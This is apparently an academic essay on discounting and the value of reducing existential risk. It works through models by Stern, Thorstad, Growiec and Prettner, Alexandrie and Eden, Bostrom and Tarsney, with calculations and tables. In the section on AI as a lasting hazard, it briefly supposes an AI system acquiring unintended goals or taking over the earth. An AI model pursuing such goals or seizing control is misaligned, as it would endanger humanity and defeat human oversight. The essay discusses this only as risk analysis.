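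Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that pure time preference only slightly weakens our obligation to reduce existential risk, and makes reducing that risk more important relative to other ways of benefiting the far future. Their second claim is right. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, and compare reducing the chance of extinction today by 1 percentage point with raising everyone's well-being by 1% from the year 500 onwards. Without discounting, the first is worth 100 years of well-being per head and the second 95. With a discount rate of 1% a year, reducing the risk is worth about 150 times as much as raising well-being, because its benefits start immediately.

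But their first claim depends on the discount rate and on how long humanity would survive. In the same example, reducing the risk is worth 100 years per head without discounting and only one with it, while an equal benefit to people alive this year keeps its full value. That hundredfold difference may not matter if the measure is cheap, but it could decide whether a government should accept serious losses to the living to make extinction slightly less likely.

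For a catastrophe 500 years away, the choice of rate matters much more. The loss at 0.1% is about 60 million times the loss at 3%. At 3%, a generation ought to let humanity go extinct in 500 years rather than give up ten minutes of well-being per person. None of the philosophical defences supports this conclusion. Discounting for kinship never gives our descendants less weight than strangers, the problem of infinite futures requires at most a tiny rate, and Mintz-Woo's estimate is only 0.12% even for climate policy.

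A government may still have good reason to deal with the nearer danger first. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that only we can prevent a catastrophe that is about to happen, while later generations will have some chance to prevent a later one. This is a reason to leave some distant dangers to people who will know more about them. It does not apply to a danger we create now that nobody will be able to undo, such as waste that later people cannot find or contain.

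## The Stern Review and Thorstad's model: discounting for the chance of extinction

Sealing nuclear waste does nothing for people in ten thousand years if humanity dies out before then. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, Stern rejected pure time preference but discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for this possibility. At that annual risk, humanity's chance of surviving the next century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

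### The hazard rate as a discount rate

Suppose that humanity has the same chance h of ending after each year, and that nobody knows which year will be the last. The probability that it is year T is (1 − h)ᵀ × h, because humanity has to survive T times and then fail to. To find the expected total well-being, we work out the total for each possible last year, multiply it by its probability and add up the results. The well-being of year t, uₜ, is part of every total in which humanity lasts at least that long, and the probabilities of those cases add up to (1 − h)ᵗ. The expected total is therefore

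u₀ + (1 − h)u₁ + (1 − h)²u₂ + (1 − h)³u₃ + …

Discounting well-being at a rate of h a year would give the same weights, but here each year's weight is the probability that humanity will still exist then.

The choice of rate has a large effect on climate policy. Dasgupta (2006) compared Stern's results with those of Nordhaus, who then used a rate that started at 3% a year and fell to about 1% over 300 years. Nordhaus put the damage from an extra ton of carbon at about $13, while Stern's review put it at about $310. Using Stern's 0.1% rate in Nordhaus's model raises Nordhaus's figure to about $150. The chance of extinction could not justify Nordhaus's starting rate, because a 3% chance of extinction each year would give humanity less than a 5% chance of surviving the century.

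Over much longer periods, even a hazard rate of 0.1% a year gives humanity only a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000 years, and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. But these figures assume that we know the rate. In the discussion under *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman cites the economist Martin Weitzman's result that when we are unsure of the right rate, the lowest plausible one determines the average over long periods. Suppose that 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally likely to be the true hazard rate. Humanity then has about an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate. If we took the average of the two rates, 0.055%, and treated it as certain, the chance would be only 0.4%.

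### Policies that change the risk

Like Mintz-Woo's rate, a fixed hazard rate is suitable for evaluating a sea wall but not a policy meant to improve humanity's chance of survival. Suppose the hazard rate, h, is 0.1% a year and an international programme could permanently halve it. If population and well-being stay constant, the expected value of humanity's future is 1/h years of well-being at the present level, so the programme would raise it from 1,000 years to 2,000.

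If extinction enters an analyst's model only through the discount rate, and he keeps that rate at 0.1%, the programme will seem to have costs and no benefits. Another analyst might estimate how much the programme adds to the chance of survival in each future year, and then discount those gains at 0.1%. She would be counting the risk of extinction twice, and so would put the benefit at about 167 years instead of 1,000. The correct method is to add up the chances of survival in each year, with and without the programme, and compare the two totals.

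In *Ethics equity and the economics of climate change* (2015), Stern called it "a basic error" to derive the value of climate policy from discount rates fixed in advance. He argued that the risks are so large that our decisions will help determine how much an extra benefit to later people is worth. The hazard rate shouldn't be fixed in advance either when a decision affects how long humanity survives.

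### The "Paradox of Doom"

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. They first compare the risk of extinction with an individual's own risk of dying. If the yearly chance of extinction is h, a selfish person with a yearly chance m of dying multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − h)(1 − m), since she has to escape both risks to enjoy it. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants multiplies it by (1 − h)(1 + n), where n is the yearly growth rate of the population. Her own risk of dying drops out because births can make up for individual deaths, though not for extinction. If the population is constant, only 1 − h remains.

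The factor 1 + n accounts for changes in the number of people who benefit. If the population doubles, a year of the same average well-being contains twice as much total well-being. Someone who cared only about the average would leave this factor out. The expected total is finite only if (1 − h)(1 + n) is less than 1, which means the population must grow more slowly than the chance of survival falls.

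Growiec and Prettner infer that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for measures against it. This would make extinction even more likely. They suggest this effect helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and disasters caused by AI.

However, their formulas take h as given and do not include any decision about prevention. Whether a greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it depends on how much of the danger would remain after preventive action. The table gives the gain from three preventive measures, in years of humanity's present well-being. The first measure addresses a danger that arises only this year, after which the hazard rate is 0.1% a year. The other two address a lasting hazard.

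| Danger | Measure | Gain if the danger is smaller | Gain if the danger is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single risk of 1% or 10% | Removes it | 10 years | 100 years |
| A lasting hazard of 0.2% or 0.4% a year | Halves it | 500 years | 250 years |
| A lasting hazard of 0.2% or 0.4% a year | Reduces it to 0.1% | 500 years | 750 years |

The claim is false for the single danger. A higher risk reduces the expected value of everything that comes later, and prevention would avoid exactly this loss, so saving humanity from a 10% risk is worth ten times as much as saving it from a 1% risk.

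With a lasting hazard, the claim is true if the measure removes a fixed proportion of the risk, because a larger hazard then leaves humanity in more danger afterwards, but not if the measure would reduce the hazard to the same level whatever its initial size. The paradox therefore concerns the dangers that remain after a measure is taken. If the later hazard in the first case were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, removing the single risk would be worth a tenth as much.

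Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe a measure will lower the risk. But hardly anyone would pay for a measure against extinction without believing this, so the exception covers most of the decisions the paradox is about. Growiec and Prettner also say that governments now act as if the risk of extinction were close to zero. If so, fear of extinction cannot be making those governments impatient. The paradox may still hold for investments that take a long time to pay off, since a society that expects to be destroyed soon has less reason to begin fifty years of research.

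### Thorstad's result

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model that does include prevention. People often believe both that the risk of existential catastrophe is very high, as Ord does when he puts it at one in six by 2100, and that reducing this risk is astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. His model builds on one by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as he acknowledged in the earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

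In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk h, and all existential catastrophes are extinctions. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + v(1 − h)³ + … = v(1 − h)/h.

The future is worth four times as much as one century if h is 20%, and 999 times as much if h is 0.1%.

Suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from h to (1 − f)h, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by fh. If humanity survives, it gains the value of this century and of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − h)/h = v/h. The expected gain is therefore fh × v/h = fv.

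The risk h cancels out. If h is 20% and we reduce it by a tenth, to 18%, the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. If h is 2%, reducing it by a tenth also gains 0.1v, because our chance of preventing extinction is a tenth as large but the future we would save is ten times as valuable.

A gain of 0.1v is still as good as ten extra years of well-being for the whole of humanity, which would justify enormous spending. Thorstad's result matters more for those who think that even a tiny reduction in risk outweighs almost anything else. On his model, removing a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century of human well-being. If 10 billion people are born each century, that is about a hundredth of a life. Thorstad says that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. He accepts that work against extinction may be well worth funding, but does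 not accept that its value is astronomical.

Thorstad suggests that critics of longtermism could appeal to the risk of extinction, rather than pure time preference, to avoid giving the far future overwhelming weight. A risk of 20% a century amounts to about 0.22% a year, more than twice Stern's rate. Such a risk would also make utilitarianism less demanding, since there is less reason to make sacrifices for a future that will probably never arrive.

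Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If we measure reductions in percentage points, each point is worth less when the risk is high. Removing one point from a risk of 20% gains 0.05v, while removing one point from a risk of 2% gains 0.5v. Reducing the higher risk could still be the better use of money, because a large and neglected danger may be much cheaper to reduce by a point.

He also allows later centuries to be more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them. If the risk is 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.5v when the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, and 4.5v when it grows with the square of that number. If the risk is 0.2% per century, the same proportional reduction gains 50v in the first case and 49,950v in the second, so growth in value raises the gain much more when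 the risk is low. If all centuries are equally valuable, even reducing a 20% risk by a tenth in every century gains only five-ninths of v.

### A time of perils

Reducing the risk this century is worth much more if the risk will fall later. Let k be the risk in each century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth v/k, so reducing this century's risk, h, by a fraction f gains fhv/k. With h at 20%, f at 10% and k at 0.01%, the gain is 0.02 × 10,000v, or 200v. This is 2,000 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%. In this case, a higher risk this century makes prevention more valuable, as with the single danger in the previous table.

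Aschenbrenner's "time of perils", a phrase taken from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is a hypothesis of this kind. Prevention is astronomically valuable only if a strong form of the hypothesis is true. The next table shows the gain from reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18%, depending on how long the 20% risk would otherwise last and how low it falls afterwards.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
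|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

A long period of danger makes prevention less valuable because humanity will probably not reach safety anyway. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that risk every day for a year. The first should try hard to survive, because she has a long life ahead of her if she does. The second is almost certain to die within the year whatever he does this weekend, so he would do better to enjoy the time he has.

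Sagan thought that humanity was in danger because it had become powerful before it became wise. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how wisdom or such virtues would reduce the risk a thousandfold. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. Voters might also reject a government far more patient than they were.

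Aschenbrenner, who later developed his argument with the economist Philip Trammell, proposes a more definite mechanism. As Thorstad describes the original model, society divides its workers between producing consumption goods and producing safety. Consumption raises the risk of extinction, and safety lowers it. The risk is proportional to Cᵋ ÷ Hᵝ, where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and the exponents ε and β measure how strongly C and H affect the risk. If both exponents are 1, doubling consumption while tripling safety reduces the risk by a third.

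As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose by dying. A society that allocated its workers optimally would therefore move more and more of them into safety work. The risk might rise at first, but under certain conditions it would then fall fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve. In an online discussion of Thorstad's working paper, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one contributor suspected that the result depends on assuming that safety research reduces the risk both exponentially and quickly.

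Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that consumption is not the main source of the danger. Engineered diseases and AI become more dangerous as technology advances, and technology contributes to both sectors of Aschenbrenner's economy. Some safety research also creates new risks. A method for deflecting asteroids away from the earth could be used to deflect one towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing this technology would be a bad idea. We also can't expect societies to allocate their workers in the best way, because every country benefits when another pays to prevent extinction, and so each has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

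Settling other planets, which some people expect to make humanity safe, would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the total risk from natural causes this century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive a hostile AI that had taken over the earth, or a disease whose makers could carry it there too. A colony many light years away would have more time to prepare, but establishing one would take many thousands of years.

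### AI as a transition or a lasting hazard

Thorstad mentions only in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, by putting civilisation under the control of a single authority able to manage the other risks. He leaves the question for others because it is too complicated for one paper. This is a large omission. Many people who think the present risk is high do so mainly because of AI, so they need to know whether that danger would continue if humanity survived the arrival of very capable systems.

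*The discount rate is not zero* argues that AI would remain dangerous. A system might have the intended goals at first and acquire different ones later, or someone might steal or manipulate it. AI would then resemble nuclear weapons, which governments have to guard for as long as they exist. The essay also argues that people will keep inventing new dangers, and that dangerous technologies tend to become cheaper and more widely available. It assumes a long-run risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century, and estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years.

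Shulman disagrees. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity will reach a very stable state within a few centuries if it survives. Cheap detection and sterilisation would protect people from engineered diseases, and industries that could make everything locally would recover quickly from disruption. Countries could use jointly built and inspected AI systems to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. If a hostile AI still appeared, he argues, it would have few resources and would face vast numbers of AI systems on humanity's side. He puts the risk in such a state at about one in a million per century, setting aside the possibility that our world is a simulation that someone might switch off.

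The views have very different implications for prevention. Suppose the risk this century is 10%, all of it from AI, and a safety research programme would reduce it to 9%.

| After AI arrives | Risk per century | Gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains just as dangerous | 10% | 0.1v |
| AI is safe, but other dangers continue | 1% | 1v |
| AI is safe and suppresses other dangers | 0.01% | 100v |

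The middle row shows that the value is not astronomical just because humanity has to survive the AI transition only once. If other risks continue at 1% a century, humanity can expect to last only about 10,000 more years. The value becomes astronomical only if something also reduces those risks and keeps them low for hundreds of thousands of years. Shulman's enforced treaties might do this, but they would require systems that stayed reliable for that whole period. A political order that nobody could ever change might also preserve bad values, and the survivors' future could then be worth much less than v per century.

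If AI is a single transition, a measure also has to make that transition safer, not just delay it. Another contributor to the same discussion imagines ten billion people who will be safe for ever if they survive the next ten years. Delaying their extinction by one second would add only 317 years of human life in total, even though an endless future was at stake. Slowing AI development could similarly add five years to everyone's life without changing the risk. The programme in the table is worth 100v only if the percentage point of risk it removes does not return when AI arrives.

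### Replies to Thorstad

Most of the debate about Thorstad's work has been in blog posts and online discussions. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked whether any leading longtermist or effective altruist organisation had answered him, beyond comments on a forum. Mathers also pointed out that estimates of the future population might omit factors that would raise them as well as factors that would lower them, and that Thorstad had probably not searched equally hard for both.

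Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to believe in a time of perils. The most important reply is that prevention may still have a very high expected value even if the hypothesis is probably false. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 20% a century, and a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this one. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth then gains 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 200v, or about 2.1v. About 95% of that gain comes from the case where the risk falls, which would contribute less than the other case only if its probability were below about 1 in 2,000. Shulman makes the same kind of argument against *The discount rate is not zero*, whose conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never reach a safe state.

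Uncertainty about the risk helps the case for astronomical value only if the risk may change. If we know that the risk will be the same in every century but do not know how high it is, the gain from a given proportional reduction this century is fv at each possible level, and so fv on average. Weitzman's result greatly affects how long humanity can expect to last, but it does not affect this gain. Thorstad is therefore right that the case for astronomical value depends on a fall in risk, although supporters do not need to show that a fall is likely.

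In a later paper, Thorstad criticises estimates of the value of prevention for neglecting how small risks accumulate. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), who rejects the argument, gives an example in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If the risk of extinction is 0.001% per thousand years, humanity has only about a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a billion years, but it would still last 100 million years on average. Cumulative risk therefore refutes the assumption that survivors will last a billion years, but the expected future is still very large if the risk is that low.

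### Catastrophes with survivors

Parfit imagined a war that kills 99% of humanity and another that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all later generations from existing. This assumes that the survivors of the first war would eventually restore the population. Alexandrie and Eden examine that assumption in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), a working paper that became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

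Alexandrie and Eden compare catastrophes by their "long-term value ratio", the percentage of all current and future lives lost to a catastrophe divided by the percentage of the current population it kills. For extinction in the near future, the ratio is 100 ÷ 100, or 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people now but the population recovers enough that only 1% of all lives are lost, the ratio is 0.1. If the population stays 10% lower permanently after such a disaster, the ratio is 1.

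This ratio determines where a longtermist donor should give if governments already spend their safety budgets in the way that best protects people alive today. In that case, the next pound would save the same number of present lives whichever danger it was spent on, so the dangers would differ only in how much each would affect later generations. The assumption about government spending is strong. If governments neglect extinction more than other disasters, even judged only by present lives saved, the next pound could do more good if spent on preventing extinction, whatever the ratios are.

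Whether a population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden consider three models. In the first, social norms determine family size, so losing half the population leaves it half as large as it would otherwise have been, at least until the norms change. Preventing that disaster is then as cost-effective as preventing extinction. In the second, which comes from Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. The survivors each have more land, become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level, so extinction is more than twice as bad as losing half the population.

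In the third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a shortage of workers raises wages, which makes children more affordable but also makes it more costly to take time off to care for them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than about 13% of people. After larger disasters it falls further, and the ratio is highest for a disaster that kills about 35%. Alexandrie and Eden warn readers not to rely on these figures, but conclude that preventing some smaller catastrophes could be more cost-effective than preventing extinction.

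They give a more general argument about catastrophes that also destroy property. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all factories, buildings and other capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages stay the same, and in standard economic models people have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population is therefore permanently half as large as it would otherwise have been. If land limits the population, as in Malthus's model, this happens only if the war also ruins half of the land. The argument leaves out technological progress, which may be slower in a smaller population.

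The same reasoning could make saving one life today very valuable. Alexandrie and Eden combine bed nets, at about $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of capital, so that the person saved adds to the population without reducing other people's capital. At that rate, $100 saves about 0.0022 of a life. If the effect on the population is permanent and there will be 10²⁴ future lives, as one estimate has it, this adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives in the long run. They cite an estimate of 2 × 10⁸ lives for spending $100 on preventing engineered pandemics. They do not take their own figure literally, since it assumes that the Barro-Becker model will hold for as long as humanity lasts.

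*The discount rate is not zero* gives a lower estimate, in which saving one person today adds about 93 people over the next 8,200 years, if humanity lasts that long and people live for 88 years on average. A contributor to the discussion objects that later generations may have more children until the population reaches the number the earth can support. In that case a single death would prevent at most a couple of later lives, while extinction would still prevent all of them.

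Demographers cannot tell us which model will describe the distant future. Fertility is now below replacement level in many countries, which counts against Malthus's model, but Alexandrie and Eden note that AI could make it relevant again if machines multiplied until they ran short of energy or land. A high hazard rate does not help us choose between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters with permanent effects, because it shortens the future that each would damage. In practice, a government may not have to choose, since a programme to detect new diseases early reduces the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity as well as the chance of one that kills everyone.

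## Bostrom's estimate of the future at stake, and Tarsney's test of it

Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, and it can support only so many people at once. If humanity settled other star systems, far more people could live, so extinction would prevent far more lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other star systems.

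### Lives lost with every second

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered the Virgo Supercluster, a region of space containing our galaxy and, by his figures, about 10¹³ stars. He cited an estimate that a computer built around a star and powered by it could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If a computer that performed the same computations as a brain would have the same experiences, each star could support 10²⁵ minds at once, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.

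If each of these people lives for a century, 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century the supercluster stays unsettled, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so Bostrom put the loss at roughly 10²⁹ lives per second. He also gave a more cautious estimate that leaves out simulated minds. With ten billion biological humans around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost with each second of delay, over a thousand times the present population of the Earth.

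Bostrom assumed that these lives would be worth living. He considered this a modest assumption, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide decent living conditions.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom concluded from these figures that a utilitarian should put safety first, although they seem to show that she should do everything she can to speed up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions could speed up or delay settlement by only years or decades. A delay would therefore lose a tiny part of the future, far less than an existential catastrophe, which would destroy nearly all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, and he reduced the utilitarian rule to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

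To check the figure, suppose that humanity is nearly certain to survive and would then fill the supercluster for a billion years. Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point adds 1% of a billion years, or ten million expected years of full occupation, and a delay of ten million years would cancel that gain. If survival is less certain, it takes a longer delay to cancel the gain, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway.

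This treats the supercluster as if people could fill it all at once. If the number of settled stars instead grows with the cube of time until a fixed end date, a delay removes the last and most populous years. One percentage point is then worth only 2.5 million years of delay for every billion years the stars last. Bostrom's figure would need a future of more than four billion years, which still fits his premise.

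The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. If humanity runs a 0.1% risk of extinction in each year of the delay, ten years of waiting cancel a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Pure time preference also shortens the delay worth accepting. At ρ = 1% a year, postponing the entire future by one year lowers its value by about 1%, so a percentage point of risk is worth one year of delay instead of ten million. Leaving aside the deaths from delayed medicine, the five-year slowdown in AI development is worthwhile on Bostrom's figure if it lowers the risk of extinction by five in a billion, but at ρ = 1% it has to lower the risk by about five percentage points.

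Bostrom thought that his estimate of the waste could survive some discounting. Whether it does depends on when settlement happens as well as on the discount rate. At 1% a year, 10²⁹ lives a thousand years from now count for about 5 × 10²⁴ lives today. Ten thousand years from now, they count for far less than one. Bostrom added in a note that it is unclear whether utilitarians can avoid time discounting altogether if our acts might affect infinitely many people.

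The priority of safety depends on the impersonal view too. On a person-affecting view, Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would take about forty years from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this was comparable in scale to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else. But if medical advances stopped ageing, some of those people might live long enough to benefit from settling space, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below 1%. They would then want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely. Bostrom later modelled this conflict between speed and safety in detail.

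### Strong longtermism

In 2013 Bostrom argued that, even on his most conservative assumptions, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one chance in a hundred million, so the claim requires 10¹⁶ future lives. Earth alone would provide that many if it supported a billion people at a time, each living a century, for a billion years. But the claim assumes that the survivors would last that long. If they have only a 0.1% chance of doing so, and we count nothing if they don't, the same reduction in risk is worth 100,000 lives.

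Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend a more demanding view. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. This claim is about value, while a second version of strong longtermism is about what people ought to do.

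Greaves and MacAskill argue for the first version on the grounds that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, and that we can do things now that have a lasting effect on it, such as preventing extinction. For example, they estimate that early programmes to detect dangerous asteroids cost about fourteen cents for each life saved, counting the expected lives of future people, compared with GiveWell's figure of about $4,500 for bednets. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard case for longtermism concerns only a small set of risks and decisions, so it does not imply that people should think about the far future whenever they act.

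Greaves and MacAskill move from what is best to what people ought to do by arguing that when enough is at stake, other moral considerations become insignificant in comparison. They restrict this claim to decisions that require no great personal sacrifice and violate no serious constraint, such as a prohibition on killing. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen calls the underlying idea the "Stakes Principle" and argues that there are strong grounds to reject it. A strict utilitarian does not need the principle, since she already thinks that people ought to do whatever is best. For her, the case depends on whether our influence on the future would last.

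### Cubic growth against a constant discount rate

Settlers spreading out from Earth at a steady speed, which could not exceed the speed of light, would occupy a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time. The sphere's volume, and roughly the number of stars inside it, would grow with the cube of time. If each settled star supports the same population, the value of each year would also grow with the cube of time.

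Discounting at a constant rate r multiplies the value of year t by e^(−rt), so the weighted value is proportional to t³e^(−rt). The t³ term grows by about 3/t a year, which is 0.3% after a thousand years of settlement and 0.003% after a hundred thousand, while the discount rate stays at r. Once t passes 3/r, discounting removes more value each year than settlement adds, and the weighted value falls towards zero. Between the millionth and the two-millionth year, the settled volume grows eightfold, but a discount rate of 0.01% a year reduces the weight by a factor of about 10⁴³. Growth in value could offset the discount indefinitely only if it were also exponential, which would require the value supported by each star to increase without limit.

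The total over all time is therefore finite for any positive rate r, but it may still be huge. It is proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing the rate by ten multiplies the total by 10,000. The weighted value of a year peaks after 300 years at a rate of 1%, after 30,000 years at 0.01%, and after three billion years at one in a billion. A utilitarian who sets ρ at zero still has to ask whether something else acts as a discount rate and, if so, how high that rate is.

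### Tarsney's comparison

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney tries to answer this. He starts from the worry that we may be unable to predict how to improve the far future. Studies of political and economic forecasting often find that experts do little better than chance, and that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead the events are. He then compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health in poor countries, which would provide 10,000 healthy years of life if saving a life costs about $3,000 and adds 30 healthy years. The other is research to make extinction less likely, for example by preventing new pandemics. He counts only the benefits of this research that come more than a thousand years from now.

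Later events could cancel these benefits in two ways. Humanity might survive because of the research but die out later anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, so the universe would still have contained a civilisation. Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events" and uses r for their average number per year. The chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). Smart had assumed that remote effects usually fade, and r measures how fast.

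The expected value of the research is

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ·n(t)) e^(−rt) dt,

with time running from a thousand years ahead until the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years later. Here p is the increase in the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, vₑ is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, vₛ is the yearly value per settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars that settlers have reached by year t.

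Tarsney chooses most of his values to be unfavorable to longtermism. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing but humanity's survival for a thousand years, the chance of surviving that period would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work available in that time, so its share of the increase, p, is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that Earth provides 6 billion healthy years of life each year, and that an average settled star provides 300 million. Settlement starts in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, first through the 200 billion stars of our galaxy and then through the much emptier space beyond.

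Tarsney finds r the hardest parameter to estimate, so he tries a wide range of values. The table gives his results in healthy years of life, for comparison with the 10,000 gained through public health.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Research, if humanity stays on Earth | Research, if humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
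| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in a million | 120 | 470 billion |

If humanity settles space, the research is better than public health as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below one event in about 80 million years, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. If the 0.1% annual risk of extinction that Stern allows for lasted forever, the research would be nearly 3,000 times worse than public health, even with settlement. As in Thorstad's model, a high risk that never falls makes prevention much less valuable.

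At r = 1 in 100,000, settlement makes the research 33,000 times better than public health, but 99% of its value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney concludes that longtermists may have reason to think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

### Uncertainty about the values

Tarsney argues that choosing one value for each quantity is a mistake, because expected value depends on the whole range of possibilities. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that humanity will ever settle space and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that r is as low as one in a million. There is then a one-in-a-million chance that the research is 47 million times better than public health, and this possibility alone makes it 47 times better in expectation.

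The same method gives even larger results for Bostrom's computers, which would provide 10²⁵ years of life per star each year, compared with 300 million in Tarsney's main calculation. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that space settlement would take this form, and the other probabilities stay the same, the research becomes more than 100 billion times better than public health. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the probability of such a future might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought this overconfident, since the technology seems feasible and future people would have understandable reasons to use it, but he accepted that such judgments are partly subjective.

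These results depend on extremely small probabilities. In the first calculation, the research must make the difference between extinction and survival, which has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the future must also be one of the one-in-a-million cases, for a joint probability of 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney accepts that the advantage of longtermist work could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Someone more optimistic about the research and space settlement might put that probability at 10⁻⁸ or more.

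### Treating small probabilities as zero

Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the willingness to give up a guaranteed good for a chance of a greater one, however small the chance, if the greater good is large enough. Tarsney also uses the word "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Anyone who maximises expected value, and thinks that value can increase without limit, is a fanatic in this sense. She would let a thousand people die for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of creating 10²⁴ happy lives, because the expected number of lives created is 10,000, ten times the number lost.

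The obvious remedy is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero, an idea with a long history. But its effect depends on how finely we divide the possible outcomes. Suppose that the cut-off is one in a million and that humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the galaxy. That chance is above the cut-off, so we would take it into account. If we list the possible futures separately by exact population, however, each may have a probability below one in a million, and we would then ignore them all.

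Tarsney describes a version that avoids this. He ranks each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes the same small probability from both ends, and compares the averages of what is left. Dividing the outcomes more finely makes no difference, because their order stays the same. He uses this only as a rough measure of how far a choice depends on extreme possibilities, by finding the smallest probability he would have to remove to change which option comes out best.

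A cut-off also causes trouble when many people act. Suppose that 100,000 donors can each lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million. If each of them rounds this down to zero, nobody gives, although together they could have lowered the risk by one percentage point. The problem can also arise for one person acting alone. If she can press a free button that has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life, then with a cut-off of one in a million she has no reason to press it. Using small probabilities to break ties would give her a reason, but she would still refuse to pay a penny to press the button, even if it had the same chance of saving everyone on Earth.

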